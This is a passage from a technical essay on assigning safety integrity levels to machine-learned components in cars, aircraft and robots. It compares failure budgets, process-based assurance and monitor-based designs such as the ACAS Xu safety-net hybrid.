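where P is the probability that the output falls within an acceptable range, L is the highest permitted frequency of dangerous failures per hour, and D is the number of times an hour that the system calls on the output. There are six performance classes. The permitted proportion of outputs outside the range falls from 0.0024 in class A to 0.0000000025 in class F.

In their example, a learned component that measures the distance to an object for a SIL 3 function must meet class E, which allows 2.5 bad measurements in 100 million. With L at the SIL 3 limit of one failure in ten million hours, that figure corresponds to four demands an hour. If the measurement errors follow a normal distribution, the acceptable range has to extend about 5.6 standard deviations to either side. A function that can tolerate an error of 50 centimetres would therefore need a component with a standard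 deviation of 9 centimetres or less. The method has the same weakness as the two-class example, because most of the evidence for a rate of one bad measurement in 40 million comes from the assumption that errors are normally distributed.

Morikawa and Matsubara scored five ways of making a learned component acceptable by adding up rough marks for cost and difficulty. The sensor method tied for the lowest score, with 5 points. Adding a safety monitor scored 7, and using three or more diverse networks scored 11. They note that engineers have little experience with the method and that the specification is not widely used. It covers only the reliability of the output, so developers would need separate evidence about how they built the component. In their reading, current standards do not permit a software requirement that states a probability of failure.

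### A failure rate for AI

Budgeting would be much simpler if a learned component had a known failure rate, as a relay does. In a 2019 presentation, Henrik Putzer of the research institute fortiss proposed such a rate, called λ<sub>AI</sub> after the usual symbol for a failure rate. Braband and Schäbe object that he gave no concise definition of it.

A year later, Putzer and Wozniak, in *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, proposed that developers deliver each AI element with an "uncertainty confidence indicator" that reflects the methods and measures applied to that element. They left the indicator's definition to later papers. An engineer can deduct a probability or a rate from a failure budget, but not a general indicator of confidence. The white paper inspired a German application rule. The rule's part on developing individual components, VDE's *Development and trustworthiness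 of autonomous/cognitive systems* (2025), is available in English.

Putzer and Wozniak also treat AI as a third kind of technology beside hardware and software. BSI's published scope for ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, similarly lists "output insufficiencies" separately from systematic errors and random hardware errors. Under that classification, a limit on random hardware failures does not automatically cover a network's wrong answers.

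### A budget for a runway-sign detector

Aircraft engineers normally set numerical failure targets only for hardware. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) sets one for a neural network that detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis, so that the system can warn the crew. Because the pilots are the main safeguard, a faulty warning is a minor failure condition, limited to one per 1,000 flight hours.

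Pai divides this limit with a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of component failures into the probability of a system failure. An earlier analysis allowed the network to miss a sign on four flights in 10,000. Pai uses half of that, 0.0002, mainly because an aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight.

The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if at least six of them contain a detection. It therefore takes seven misses to lose the sign. If each image has the same miss probability p, and the misses are independent, then

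probability of missing the sign = the sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result stays below 0.0002 as long as p is below about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a probability of about 0.00005. A network that overlooks the sign in one image out of ten could thus meet a limit of one missed sign in 5,000.

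The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Successive images of a sign look much alike, and the network processes each one without using earlier ones, so if it misses the sign in one image, it will probably miss it in the next ones too. In the extreme case, where it misses the sign in either all 12 images or none, the probability of missing it in all 12 is 0.1, which is 500 times the limit.

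Pai concedes that the images are not independent, but replies that the formula only sets the requirements. Engineers still have to verify the finished system on realistic image sequences, including against the limit for a whole sign. This is a fair answer, but it means that a good score on single images is not evidence that the network stays within its budget. By Pai's calculation, about 26,400 independent images would be enough to check the miss rate per image, but they cannot show how the misses cluster.

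### Whether the errors are random

The clustering is part of the main objection to this view, which is that a trained network's errors are repeatable, whereas the budget was meant for random failures. Khlaaf says techniques such as fault trees do not suit AI because they assume random failures. Analysts who focus on failing parts may also miss problems that arise only when the whole system interacts with its surroundings.

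Defenders of the budget reply that the inputs arrive at random even if the network's answers are fixed. Pai defines the failure probability as the total probability of the inputs that the network gets wrong. If a detector always misses people who are crouching, and one person in 10,000 crouches, it fails with a probability of 0.0001 per person.

This reply gives the number a clear meaning, but the number now describes the network and its surroundings together. The miss rate of the SMIRK braking system, for instance, depends on how many pedestrians are partly out of view. A supplier therefore cannot quote one failure rate for every use of a network. Pai accepts this limit and treats the miss probability as constant only while the input distribution stays stable.

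In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) update the estimate during operation as conditions change. Their software compares incoming data with the training data and assigns a confidence level to the component's reasoning. A Bayesian network, which links causes and effects by their probabilities, combines this confidence level with the other causes of failure. The system can then adapt its behaviour, which could make a vehicle more cautious in unfamiliar conditions. Engineers would still have to fix the failure budget before the vehicle enters service.

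Repeatable errors also make the statistics less certain. A new style of clothing that defeats a detector defeats every copy on the same day, whereas relays wear out at different times. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists such dependence among the problems with failure records from AI in use, and recommends models that allow for clustered failures. Confidence bounds that assume independent failures, like those in the two-class example, would be too narrow for such data. Operators also rarely record how many hours or tasks a system has completed, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

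### When no budget can be justified

Present components fall far short of the strictest budgets. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues put the usual target for AI models at 80 to 99% accuracy. If each answer counted as one demand, a model with 99% accuracy would have an error probability of 0.01. That is within the 0.025 that Braband and Schäbe allow at SIL 1, but it is 400 times the corresponding share at SIL 4. A smaller error probability is hard to justify by testing, because the time required grows as the permitted failure rate falls.

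Braband and Schäbe offer two alternatives to the full assessment, both of which must be supported by a risk analysis. One is to use the AI system only where its errors have no critical consequences, so that it needs no SIL. The other is to add a conventional system that has the required SIL and takes full responsibility for safety. This system would check every dangerous decision by simpler rules and block those that could cause harm. It has to be simple enough to assess by ordinary methods, which is hard to achieve for pedestrian detection, where developers turned to a neural network because they could not write the rules.

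## Second view: a level prescribes care in development, not a failure rate

Many engineers think a level only ever required developers to build software carefully, and a developer can do that for a network without being able to justify a failure budget for it. For these engineers, SIL 3 determines how thoroughly developers specify, review and test a program, but not how often it will fail. Under DO-178B, the 1992 version of the aircraft software standard, developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software" (quoted in Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, *Software safety*, 2010).

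*SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005) traces the idea to guidelines on programmable systems from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The guidelines used integrity levels because programs were likely to contain design faults, and it seemed impossible to treat such faults as probabilities. IEC 61508 later attached dangerous failure rates to the levels. As a result, a SIL is now both a target for a safety function and a label for a set of software methods. The British motor industry's 1994 guideline used phrases like "extremely improbable" instead of numbers because, according to Redmill, nobody could measure such low failure rates with confidence.

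### Systematic capability and the technique tables

IEC 61508 has a separate grade, systematic capability (SC), for the care taken in developing an element. It gives the highest SIL that the element's development makes it suitable for, and it has no failure probability attached. Peter Ladkin, a safety researcher at Bielefeld, explains it in an email that Morgan (2020) quotes in *What do we know about software reliability?* An element needs at least SC 3 to implement a SIL 3 function. Developers can claim a higher grade if they have used more of the techniques that the standard lists.

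Suppose a SIL 3 shutdown function consists of a pressure sensor, a controller and a valve. Their random hardware failures contribute 0.0002, 0.0001 and 0.0004 to the PFD, and the total of 0.0007 is within the SIL 3 limit of 0.001. The controller's program adds nothing to this total, but it needs SC 3. If the controller contained a neural network, Braband and Schäbe would deduct the network's error probability from the 0.001. Engineers who take the second view would instead examine how the developers built the network.

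Tables rate each technique at each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, neither recommended nor discouraged, or not recommended. ISO 26262 has similar tables for ASILs. *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* points out that the rail software standard has the same measures for SIL 3 as for SIL 4, and the same for SIL 1 as for SIL 2. Two rail programs could therefore go through identical development even though one function's tolerable failure rate is ten times the other's.

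The third edition of IEC 61508 keeps this approach. According to IEC, the main changes include a clearer distinction between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability (SC) that an element achieves, and new requirements for SC 3 and SC 4 and for offline development tools. Voting on the edition has closed, but IEC has not yet published it.

### Whether software has a failure probability anyway

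The definitions in the 2010 edition tie software to probability more closely than this account suggests. IEC 61508 defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its safety functions satisfactorily. Software safety integrity is the part of this that concerns dangerous systematic failures caused by software, so it ought to be a probability too. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) also finds that the two definitions count different failures. In its hypothetical example, a sensor briefly reports a false temperature spike in a chemical reactor, and the program fails to open the relief valve. The safety function has failed, but nobody was in danger, so the failure counts against the function's safety integrity but not against its software safety integrity.

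More importantly, Ladkin and Littlewood argue that software inherits a reliability requirement whether or not anyone writes one down. In the shutdown example, the hardware uses 0.0007 of the permitted 0.001. If the program fails on more than about 0.0003 of demands, the function misses SIL 3, however carefully the developers worked. IEC 61508 does not require anyone to show that the program meets this limit. Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases in which developers have shown this, and think it should be routine.

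The second view is best understood as a claim about evidence, because a program that fails too often makes the plant unsafe under any reading of the standard. Defenders of this view can accept that the program has some probability of failure but argue that nobody can demonstrate what it is, so developers should have to demonstrate care instead. Evidence of care is useful only if careful development makes dangerous failures rarer.

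### Whether careful development makes failures rarer

According to Redmill, the choice of techniques for each SIL rests on value judgements. Following the process for a SIL gives developers evidence to assess, but this evidence is usually too weak to show that the system meets the target. Redmill warns against concluding that developers have built a SIL 3 system because the customer required one and they followed the SIL 3 process, a tempting argument that the engineers Hamilton and Rees had identified.

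Bishop goes further and says that there is no technical basis for linking the recommended techniques to the failure rates. He tests the link with a formula for the highest failure rate to expect from a program after testing:

failure rate ≤ N ÷ (e × T)

where N is the number of dangerous faults left in the program, T is the number of hours of testing under realistic use, and e is about 2.718. The formula assumes that developers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure and that the pattern of use stays the same.

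Bishop's example is a 200,000-line program developed with a process suitable for SIL 1. The developers found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained when operational testing began. After 1,060 hours of testing, the formula gives a worst-case rate of one dangerous failure in 1,440 to 2,880 hours. SIL 1 allows no more than one in 100,000 hours. The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the estimate may be pessimistic. But even under a much more generous assumption, which Bishop calls unjustified, the rate is one failure in 14,000 hours, still too high for SIL 1. The system was acceptable anyway because other safeguards limited the harm.

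The size of the program also matters. With the same methods, Bishop would expect a program of 10,000 lines to contain about 0.05 dangerous faults on average, which he considers good enough for SIL 1 after the 10,000 hours of testing assumed in his general targets. After 1,060 hours, the formula would give one dangerous failure in about 58,000 hours, which is too frequent for SIL 1. A list of techniques cannot correspond to a fixed failure rate if it leaves out the program's size and the length of testing.

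In the conference talk *Issues in Safety Assurance*, Thomas (2003) called for the industry to abandon SILs. He argued that testing can't reasonably show that a system meets even the SIL 1 failure rate, so developers who have to claim such rates end up concentrating on compliance with the standard. He cited a study in which German and Mooney used static analysis, which examines a program without running it, on avionics code written to DAL A or B. They found no significant difference in defects between the two levels, and about 1% of the defects had safety implications.

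The same study offers some support for particular techniques. German and Mooney found one defect in every 6 to 60 lines of C code, but only one in 250 lines of SPARK, a restricted language designed to make programs easier to analyse. The programs presumably differed in other ways, so the language may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference between languages was at least fourfold, while the difference between levels A and B was too small to detect. Thomas wanted developers to use formal specifications and languages that tools can analyse for safety systems at every level. Several projects had reduced both defects and costs with such methods, which undermines the usual reason for reserving stronger methods for higher levels.

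Habli and colleagues call the problem an "inductive gap" between process and product. A failure rate describes how often something will happen, whereas evidence about the process affects how confident an engineer should be. A rigorous process makes test results and proofs more trustworthy, but someone still has to explain why those results show that the safety function works. Habli and colleagues recommend an explicit argument about the software itself. In the shutdown example, compliance with coding rules would be weak evidence that the valve closes in time, but an analysis of the program's longest response time would be direct evidence.

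Defenders of graded methods can accept most of this. In the email that Morgan quotes, Ladkin compares a program written in SPARK and translated by verified tools with one from a contractor whose work nobody checked. He thinks it reasonable to rely more on the first, even though nobody can say how much less often it will fail. He dislikes the standard's checklist approach, which records whether developers used formal methods but not how or why. Bishop also partly defends the levels. By his formula, each higher SIL allows only a tenth as many dangerous faults, so developers do need to work more rigorously, although it is hard to know how much a given technique helps.

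The railways have some evidence from operation. Roger Short's *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* estimates that a sample of SIL 4 signalling equipment had run for 710 million hours without causing a known accident. To be cautious, Short assumes that one accident had happened. He also assumes 100 to 1,000 unsafe failures for every accident, based on how often trains that pass a red signal go on to crash. This gives a rate between one unsafe failure in a million hours and one in ten million, which is the SIL 2 band. The true rate may be much lower, because the accident is hypothetical and the sample leaves out most of the equipment in service. A rough allowance for the missing equipment brings his estimate to the edge of the SIL 4 band.

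These figures suggest that careful development can produce very reliable software. They don't show how much of that reliability comes from SIL 4 methods, because Short had no comparable figures for equipment built to a lower level. The evidence from conventional software therefore supports a modest version of the second view, that good methods reduce faults by an unknown amount, but it does not justify inferring a failure rate from a level.

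### What IEC 61508 meant by artificial intelligence

Only one entry in the technique tables of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, the part on software, mentions AI. It lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2 and above, which could easily be mistaken for a ban on neural networks.

The entry covers only AI used to correct faults in the system. It appears in the table on software architecture, near techniques that help a running program cope with faults, such as returning to an earlier state, retrying an operation or reconfiguring itself. SMIRK's detector looks for pedestrians and corrects no faults, so the entry's rating does not apply to it. The term AI also had a broader meaning when the committee wrote the table. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) describes how the field moved from explicit logical rules to networks trained on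 large data sets. Engineers can check most rule-based software by ordinary methods, but not most trained networks.

The developers of a pedestrian detector therefore cannot cite the AI entry as either a prohibition or a permission. They would still have to meet the other tables, which were designed for hand-written code. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes that the AI entry is under review for future editions.

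### Techniques written for code

An annex to TR 5469 describes how each technique in the IEC 61508 software tables applies to AI. This often depends on whether the technique concerns the ordinary code that runs a network or the trained model itself.

| Technique | Code that runs the network | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Language restrictions and coding rules | Applicable | Very difficult to apply |
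| Tracing safety requirements into the software | Applicable as usual | Difficult when nobody can list every case, such as a pedestrian in a wheelchair |
| Certified tools | Available for converting a trained model into a program that runs | Difficult, because training usually relies on off-the-shelf software |
| Structured design and defensive programming | Applicable | Mostly not applicable to the data |
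| Probabilistic testing | Applicable | Applicable, with a target probability and a specified test set |

Techniques that examine how a program works transfer poorly to learned components. A network's code can comply with every coding rule, but its behaviour depends on millions of parameters that no reviewer can interpret. A code review would not have revealed SMIRK's weakness with pedestrians who were partly out of view. Formal verification, which proves properties of software mathematically, can cover some aspects of an AI system but hardly the whole of it, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text.

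Testing transfers to learned components much better, but probabilistic testing requires a target probability, which the second view was supposed to make unnecessary. Thomas would accept only an independently reviewed proof or statistically valid testing as evidence that a system meets a safety requirement. If nobody can prove that a network detects pedestrians, developers who accept his rule have to measure how often it fails.

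### Usage levels and technology classes

Because so many of the old techniques do not fit, standards writers have looked for other ways to match the rigour of development to the risk. TR 5469 combines its three technology classes with a usage level, which describes the AI's role:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically |
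| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but makes no automatic decisions, as in some diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Used only during development, for a function that makes no automatic decisions |
| C | Not part of the safety function, but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often it has to act |
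| D | Not part of the safety function and unable to affect it, because engineers have isolated it |

SMIRK's detector would be at usage level A1, since the car brakes without human approval. It is a deep network, so it probably belongs to class II or III. For class II at levels A1 to C, developers need an "appropriate set of requirements", which they work out for each project. At level D, they can follow existing safety standards for any class, because the AI cannot affect the safety function.

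To find the requirements for class II, developers consider data collection, training and operation in turn. For each stage they name the properties they want, choose methods to achieve them, and set criteria for accepting the results. SMIRK's developers might decide that the training data must cover people at the edge of the camera's view, count such images, and require a minimum number. Such a requirement is more relevant to a detector than a coding rule is. But the scheme contains no SILs, so a network in a SIL 1 function and one in a SIL 3 function fall into the same cell of the table if they have the same usage level and class. Developers have to decide for themselves how much more to do for SIL 3.

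Ladkin objects that TR 5469's description of AI does not fit adaptive control, one of the earliest uses of neural networks in safety-critical systems. Ladkin reads the report as describing a model that stores knowledge and a conventional algorithm that queries it. In the 1990s, NASA flew an MD-11 airliner by engine thrust alone, to show how a crew could land after losing all the usual control surfaces. A neural network translated the pilot's ordinary commands into thrust and kept learning during the flight. The network was itself part of the controller, and a wrong command from it could have caused a crash.

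The passage he quotes differs from the published text, which distinguishes the model from its parameters and says that the parameters often contain the safety-relevant knowledge. That description fits a neural controller fairly well, so this part of his criticism is somewhat weaker. He is still right that the report leaves out adaptive control of this kind, because its classification allows a system to keep learning in use only at level D, and a network that steers an aircraft could not be at level D.

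TR 5469 contains only guidance, but a series of specifications with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes the first part as requirements for AI within safety functions, for conventional functions that keep an AI system safe, and for AI that helps to design safety functions. Developers would use it together with existing safety standards. The third part, on examples of application, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

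The draft third edition of IEC 61508 relies on TS 22440 for class II software, so developers of that software cannot use the edition fully until TS 22440 is ready. The edition's new rules for offline tools may also affect them, since the software that trains a network is an offline tool.

### Cars and aircraft

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts the car safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. Hazard analysis still follows those two standards, so an AI component receives its ASIL in the usual way. Engineers then derive more specific requirements for the data, the range of inputs, and the errors the component may make. For SMIRK's ASIL C goal of not braking without cause, they might limit the rate of false detections and specify which roadside objects the test images must include.

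The ASIL influences the choice of methods less for AI than for ordinary software. ISO explains that AI has too many applications, and is changing too quickly, for a standard to set detailed requirements on the process or the product. Each project therefore has to make its own argument that the AI is safe enough. This resembles the argument about the product that Habli and colleagues recommended in 2010, and it avoids giving credit for irrelevant techniques. However, two teams working to ASIL C could choose quite different methods, and an assessor would have to judge both arguments without a common list to compare them with.

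Aircraft engineers are more used to objectives than to lists of techniques. Under DO-178B, the software level determines how many objectives developers must meet and how independent the checks must be, as Habli and colleagues describe. The European aviation regulator, EASA, has extended this approach to trained models under the name "learning assurance". Developers must show that they managed the data and the training properly, and that the trained model performs as intended on data it has not seen. More of these objectives apply at higher assurance levels. This approach links rigour to the level, which TR 5469's table does not, but the link still depends on judgement about which objectives matter most.

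### Evidence for the new methods

Bishop could connect development methods to failures indirectly, through the number of faults left in a program. Developers can count the faults they find, fix them one at a time, and estimate how many remain. His assumption that each correction removes a fault does not hold for a trained network, because retraining can cause new errors. The link between careful development and fewer failures is therefore weaker for learned components than for ordinary programs.

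No one also seems to have compared learned components built to different levels, as German and Mooney did for avionics. Such a study should be easier for learned components, because networks make errors often enough to count. Researchers could train two detectors for the same task, one with basic methods and one with everything a high level would require, and test both on the same independent images. The result would not establish a SIL 3 failure rate, which depends on much rarer events, but it would show whether the extra work reduced errors at all. A checklist alone cannot show this, and an assessor using one would probably give SMIRK's developers credit for their second network even though it made missed pedestrians more common.

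## Third view: the learned component should carry little or no integrity rating

If nobody can justify a failure budget for a network, or show that careful training makes it fail less often, engineers can try to design the system so that safety doesn't depend on the network. Braband and Schäbe suggested adding a conventional system that blocks dangerous decisions. Morikawa and Matsubara call such a system a safety monitor. In their account, the monitor takes over the SIL or ASIL assigned to the network in the hazard analysis, and the network becomes QM.

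The arrangement also makes retraining easier. Morikawa and Matsubara expect engineers to revalidate the whole learned system every time they retrain it. If the safety argument rests on the monitor, most of its evidence remains valid when the network changes.

### Splitting an ASIL

Car engineers can lower a component's rating through ASIL decomposition. They replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones, each of which would be enough to satisfy the original. Mohan (2018), in *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*, lists the splits that ISO 26262 permits:

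| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | D(D) + QM(D), C(D) + A(D), or B(D) + B(D) |
| ASIL C | C(C) + QM(C), or B(C) + A(C) |
| ASIL B | B(B) + QM(B), or A(B) + A(B) |
| ASIL A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets is the original level. An element marked B(D) was developed to ASIL B but serves an ASIL D goal together with a partner, so it should not serve such a goal alone. If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the two parts of every split add up to the original level. The arithmetic is a convention about development effort, not a calculation of failure rates.

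The two elements must be independent enough that a single fault cannot defeat both and a failure in one cannot spread to the other. Otherwise both requirements keep the original ASIL, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains. A network and a monitor that rely on the same camera would probably not qualify.

The pedestrian braking system SMIRK shows how hard it can be to get a network down to QM. Its goal of avoiding ghost braking has an illustrative rating of ASIL C. If the car brakes only when both the network and a separate radar check call for it, either one can prevent ghost braking, so the radar check could take C(C) and the network QM(C). But the radar check would have to recognise an empty road on its own, and SMIRK's radar detects objects, not people. Requiring both to agree also works against SMIRK's other goal, braking for pedestrians,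 which is rated ASIL A. A miss by either element stops the car from braking, so the elements are not redundant for that goal and both inherit ASIL A.

### The aircraft rule

ARP4754A has a similar rule for aircraft. Engineers identify the members of a design whose errors, alone or together, could cause a failure condition. If a single member could cause a catastrophic condition, it needs DAL A. If several independent members would have to fail together to cause one, engineers can develop either one member to DAL A or two to DAL B, and any others to at least DAL C.

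A learned component that contributes to a catastrophic condition therefore can't fall to the aviation equivalent of QM, but DAL C may be achievable. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have fitted learned components into conventional aviation processes up to DAL C for a few applications, such as classifying runway signs.

### Proposer, monitor and fallback

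In the most common design, a learned element proposes an action, a conventional monitor checks it, and a fallback takes over if the check fails. A lane-keeping example comes from Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes the safety work behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams. If a network does the steering, the design works as follows:

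1. The network estimates where the lane is and proposes a steering command.
2. A limiter compares the command with a fixed maximum. It doesn't need to know where the lane is.
3. The limiter passes an acceptable command to the steering and reduces one that is too strong.
4. The driver corrects any smaller error that gets through.

A driver cannot counteract extreme steering even with both hands on the wheel, so the limiter needs ASIL D. A driver can easily correct a gentle drift out of the lane, so the rest of the system can usually be QM. Werling and colleagues would give that part an ordinary performance target, such as one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours, which test drives can check.

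Monitors may also have to handle late network outputs. Running networks on graphics processors shortens their average response time but makes delays highly variable, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A Simplex architecture pairs a capable but untrusted controller with a simpler, trusted one. The paper's version separates the computations into two isolated domains on the same computer and uses a safety monitor to trigger switching between the controllers.

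The network's error rate still matters when the network is rated QM. Suppose the system is allowed to fail dangerously at most once in 100 million hours, and the network proposes something dangerous once in 100 hours. The monitor can then miss only one dangerous proposal in a million. If retraining made such proposals twice as common, the monitor could miss only one in two million, even though neither component's rating had changed.

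### The ACAS Xu hybrid

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. About once a second, it takes the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft relative to its own, the time until the two lose vertical separation, and its previous advice. For horizontal avoidance, it chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Its designers calculated the expected cost of each advisory in advance and stored the results in tables of about 4 GB. Christensen and colleagues mention a current flight computer with 512 MB of memory, about an eighth of the size of the tables.

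Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained neural networks to approximate the tables. The networks performed as well as the originals in simulation, but a single wrong advisory could still turn a drone towards the other aircraft. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, therefore kept part of the original tables as a "safety net". They built the hybrid in five steps:

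1. They trained the networks on the whole table. Overfitting was welcome because the aim was to reproduce the table, not to handle new data.
2. They divided the possible inputs into boxes, with neighbouring table entries at the corners.
3. For each box, verification software worked out which advisories the network could give anywhere inside it. The box passed if the table allowed all of them there.
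4. They stored the table's answers for the boxes that failed.
5. In flight, a conventional check module finds the current box. If that box is in the safety net, the table's answer applies, and otherwise the network's does.

The verification covered only cases with both speeds fixed and vertical separation already lost, 304,000 boxes in all. A fast tool, which can prove that a box passes but not that it fails, took about 15 minutes. Slower tools took 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it left undecided.

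For a set of networks from earlier work, the failed boxes took up 974 kB, or about 13% of all boxes at 24 bytes each. Damour and colleagues' own networks had far fewer failed boxes. They report about 4 kB for each of two designs, while Christensen and colleagues cite 162 kB and 39 kB from the same study. Even 162 kB is only about 2% of boxes.

Published sizes for the networks also conflict. Damour and colleagues put the earlier set of 45 networks at 150 MB, but Pagetti (2023), a co-author, later gave 3 MB in a talk. Each network has about 13,300 parameters, which comes to 2.4 MB for the set at four bytes per parameter, so the smaller figure is more plausible.

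The safety net matters because the networks' errors are concentrated in dangerous encounters. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the 45 networks with the original tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99% of states where the table's answer was "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70% of states where the table called for a turn. Average accuracy can still be high because most states need no turn.

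Christensen and colleagues have since published an open version for two simplified systems, one that turns the aircraft and one that makes it climb or descend:

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| States checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| States where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

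A less accurate network needs a larger table of corrections, so accuracy affects the memory required but not the correctness of the result. This version guarantees the right answer only at the table's grid points and rounds every other state to the nearest grid point, whereas the boxes in the 2021 design also cover the states between grid points. The real system has far more states than these simplified versions, so it would need a considerably larger safety net.

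The hybrid differs from the lane-keeping design because its check module never inspects the network's answer in flight. Wherever a box has passed, that answer goes straight through, so the code that runs the network would presumably still need the full DAL. Engineers do not have to trust the training, though, because they have compared the result with a complete specification.

A complete specification also makes it possible to do without the network. Boniol and colleagues converted the tables into decision diagrams, which save space by storing repeated parts of a decision tree only once. The diagrams reproduce every advisory exactly and take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, or about 12 MB for all five. Like Christensen and colleagues' networks, they leave out the costs of the rejected advisories, which ACAS Xu needs to avoid several aircraft at once. The best-documented example of this approach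 may therefore not need a learned component for encounters with one aircraft.

Matching the tables doesn't prove the advice is safe, either. Boniol and colleagues tested ten properties that earlier researchers had proposed for the system, and four failed in at least one of the original tables.

### When the monitor has to see

The steering limiter can check a command without locating the lane. A monitor for a pedestrian detector has to detect whether somebody is there, which is the same problem the network faces. Missed pedestrians are especially difficult because, unlike ghost braking, they produce no command that a monitor can block.

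Werling and colleagues think the limiter approach stops working at Level 3, where the car drives itself in some conditions and the driver can look away. At lower levels, the limiter handles extreme errors and the driver handles moderate ones. Without an attentive driver, moderate errors become dangerous too. Every component that detects or reacts to a hazard, including the perception system, then has to meet strict requirements.

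One reply is to give the monitor an easier task, which is to brake for any solid object in the car's path rather than to recognise pedestrians. Lidar and hand-written geometric code may be able to detect such objects, but the car would then also stop for harmless ones, such as an empty cardboard box.

Another reply is to split the requirement between two different perception channels, for instance as B(D) + B(D). *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes decomposition through redundancy and diversity, and cites work that verifies that the channels are independent while the car is running. But if both channels are learned, both networks need ASIL B, so the split does not avoid rating them. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest that each redundant network may even need protection against systematic failures at the original level. The benefit also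 depends on how often the channels fail on the same inputs.

### When there is no safe state

A monitor needs a safe fallback to switch to. Schildbach points out that ISO 26262 tacitly assumes a vehicle is safe once a faulty function is switched off, but an automated vehicle has to keep operating. ACAS Xu avoids this problem because its fallback is the original table, which gives advice at least as good as the network's.

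Walking robots have no such fallback. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety system built around a two-legged robot that moves small cubes in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. If a person crosses a light curtain or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends the robot a wireless stop command. For comparison, the paper uses a Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machinery, whose parts together have about seven dangerous failures per billion hours. Two switches that cut the power account for about 1.5 of those failures.

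Cutting the power would make the robot fall over, so its balance controller has to bring it to a stop. Nobody has established a failure rate for that controller, and the computer it runs on isn't safety-rated. Ding and colleagues could assess everything up to the stop command by ordinary methods, but not the stop itself, so they claim no SIL for the complete system.

The robot needs 0.3 to 1 second to stop, and Ding and colleagues estimate that the whole reaction takes up to about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at the standard speed of 1.6 metres per second would cover nearly 1.8 metres in that time. Stopping more abruptly could make the robot fall, particularly when it has one foot in the air. The team cut the communication link in 12 trials, and the robot came to a balanced standstill every time. This is encouraging, but 12 successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as one in five.

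Engineers can reduce the problem by restricting how the machine is used. Ding and colleagues suggest limiting the robot's walking speed to what its balance controller can recover from, and adding physical protection against falls. They also mention a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes before it loses that ability. Such a monitor might prevent some falls, but it gives only a probability and would raise the same rating problem as any other learned component. BMW's system works only in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, where stopping in the lane is presumably much less dangerous than on an open motorway.

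### False interventions

A cautious monitor will sometimes intervene when nothing is wrong. Suppose a braking monitor checks the road ten times a second and wrongly detects danger once in a million checks. If the errors are independent, the car brakes for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving, or about once a month for someone who drives an hour a day. Pilots already have this problem with TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system now in use. Christensen and colleagues say it often raises false alerts and adds to the crew's workload.

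A false stop can be as dangerous as ghost braking in a car, and it can also make a walking robot fall. The monitor therefore has to meet integrity requirements for both missed and false interventions. Ding and colleagues have not yet measured how often their system stops the robot unnecessarily.

Voting can reduce both misses and false detections. Werling and colleagues give an example in which a camera, a lidar and a radar missed 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively in 1,000 encounters, and they estimate miss probabilities of about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. The table shows what different voting rules would achieve if the sensors failed independently and, for illustration, each sensor's probability of a false detection equalled its miss probability.

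| The car brakes if | Missed pedestrian | False braking |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor detects a pedestrian | 6 in a billion | 6 in 1,000 |
| At least two sensors do | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 90,000 |
| All three sensors do | 6 in 1,000 | 6 in a billion |

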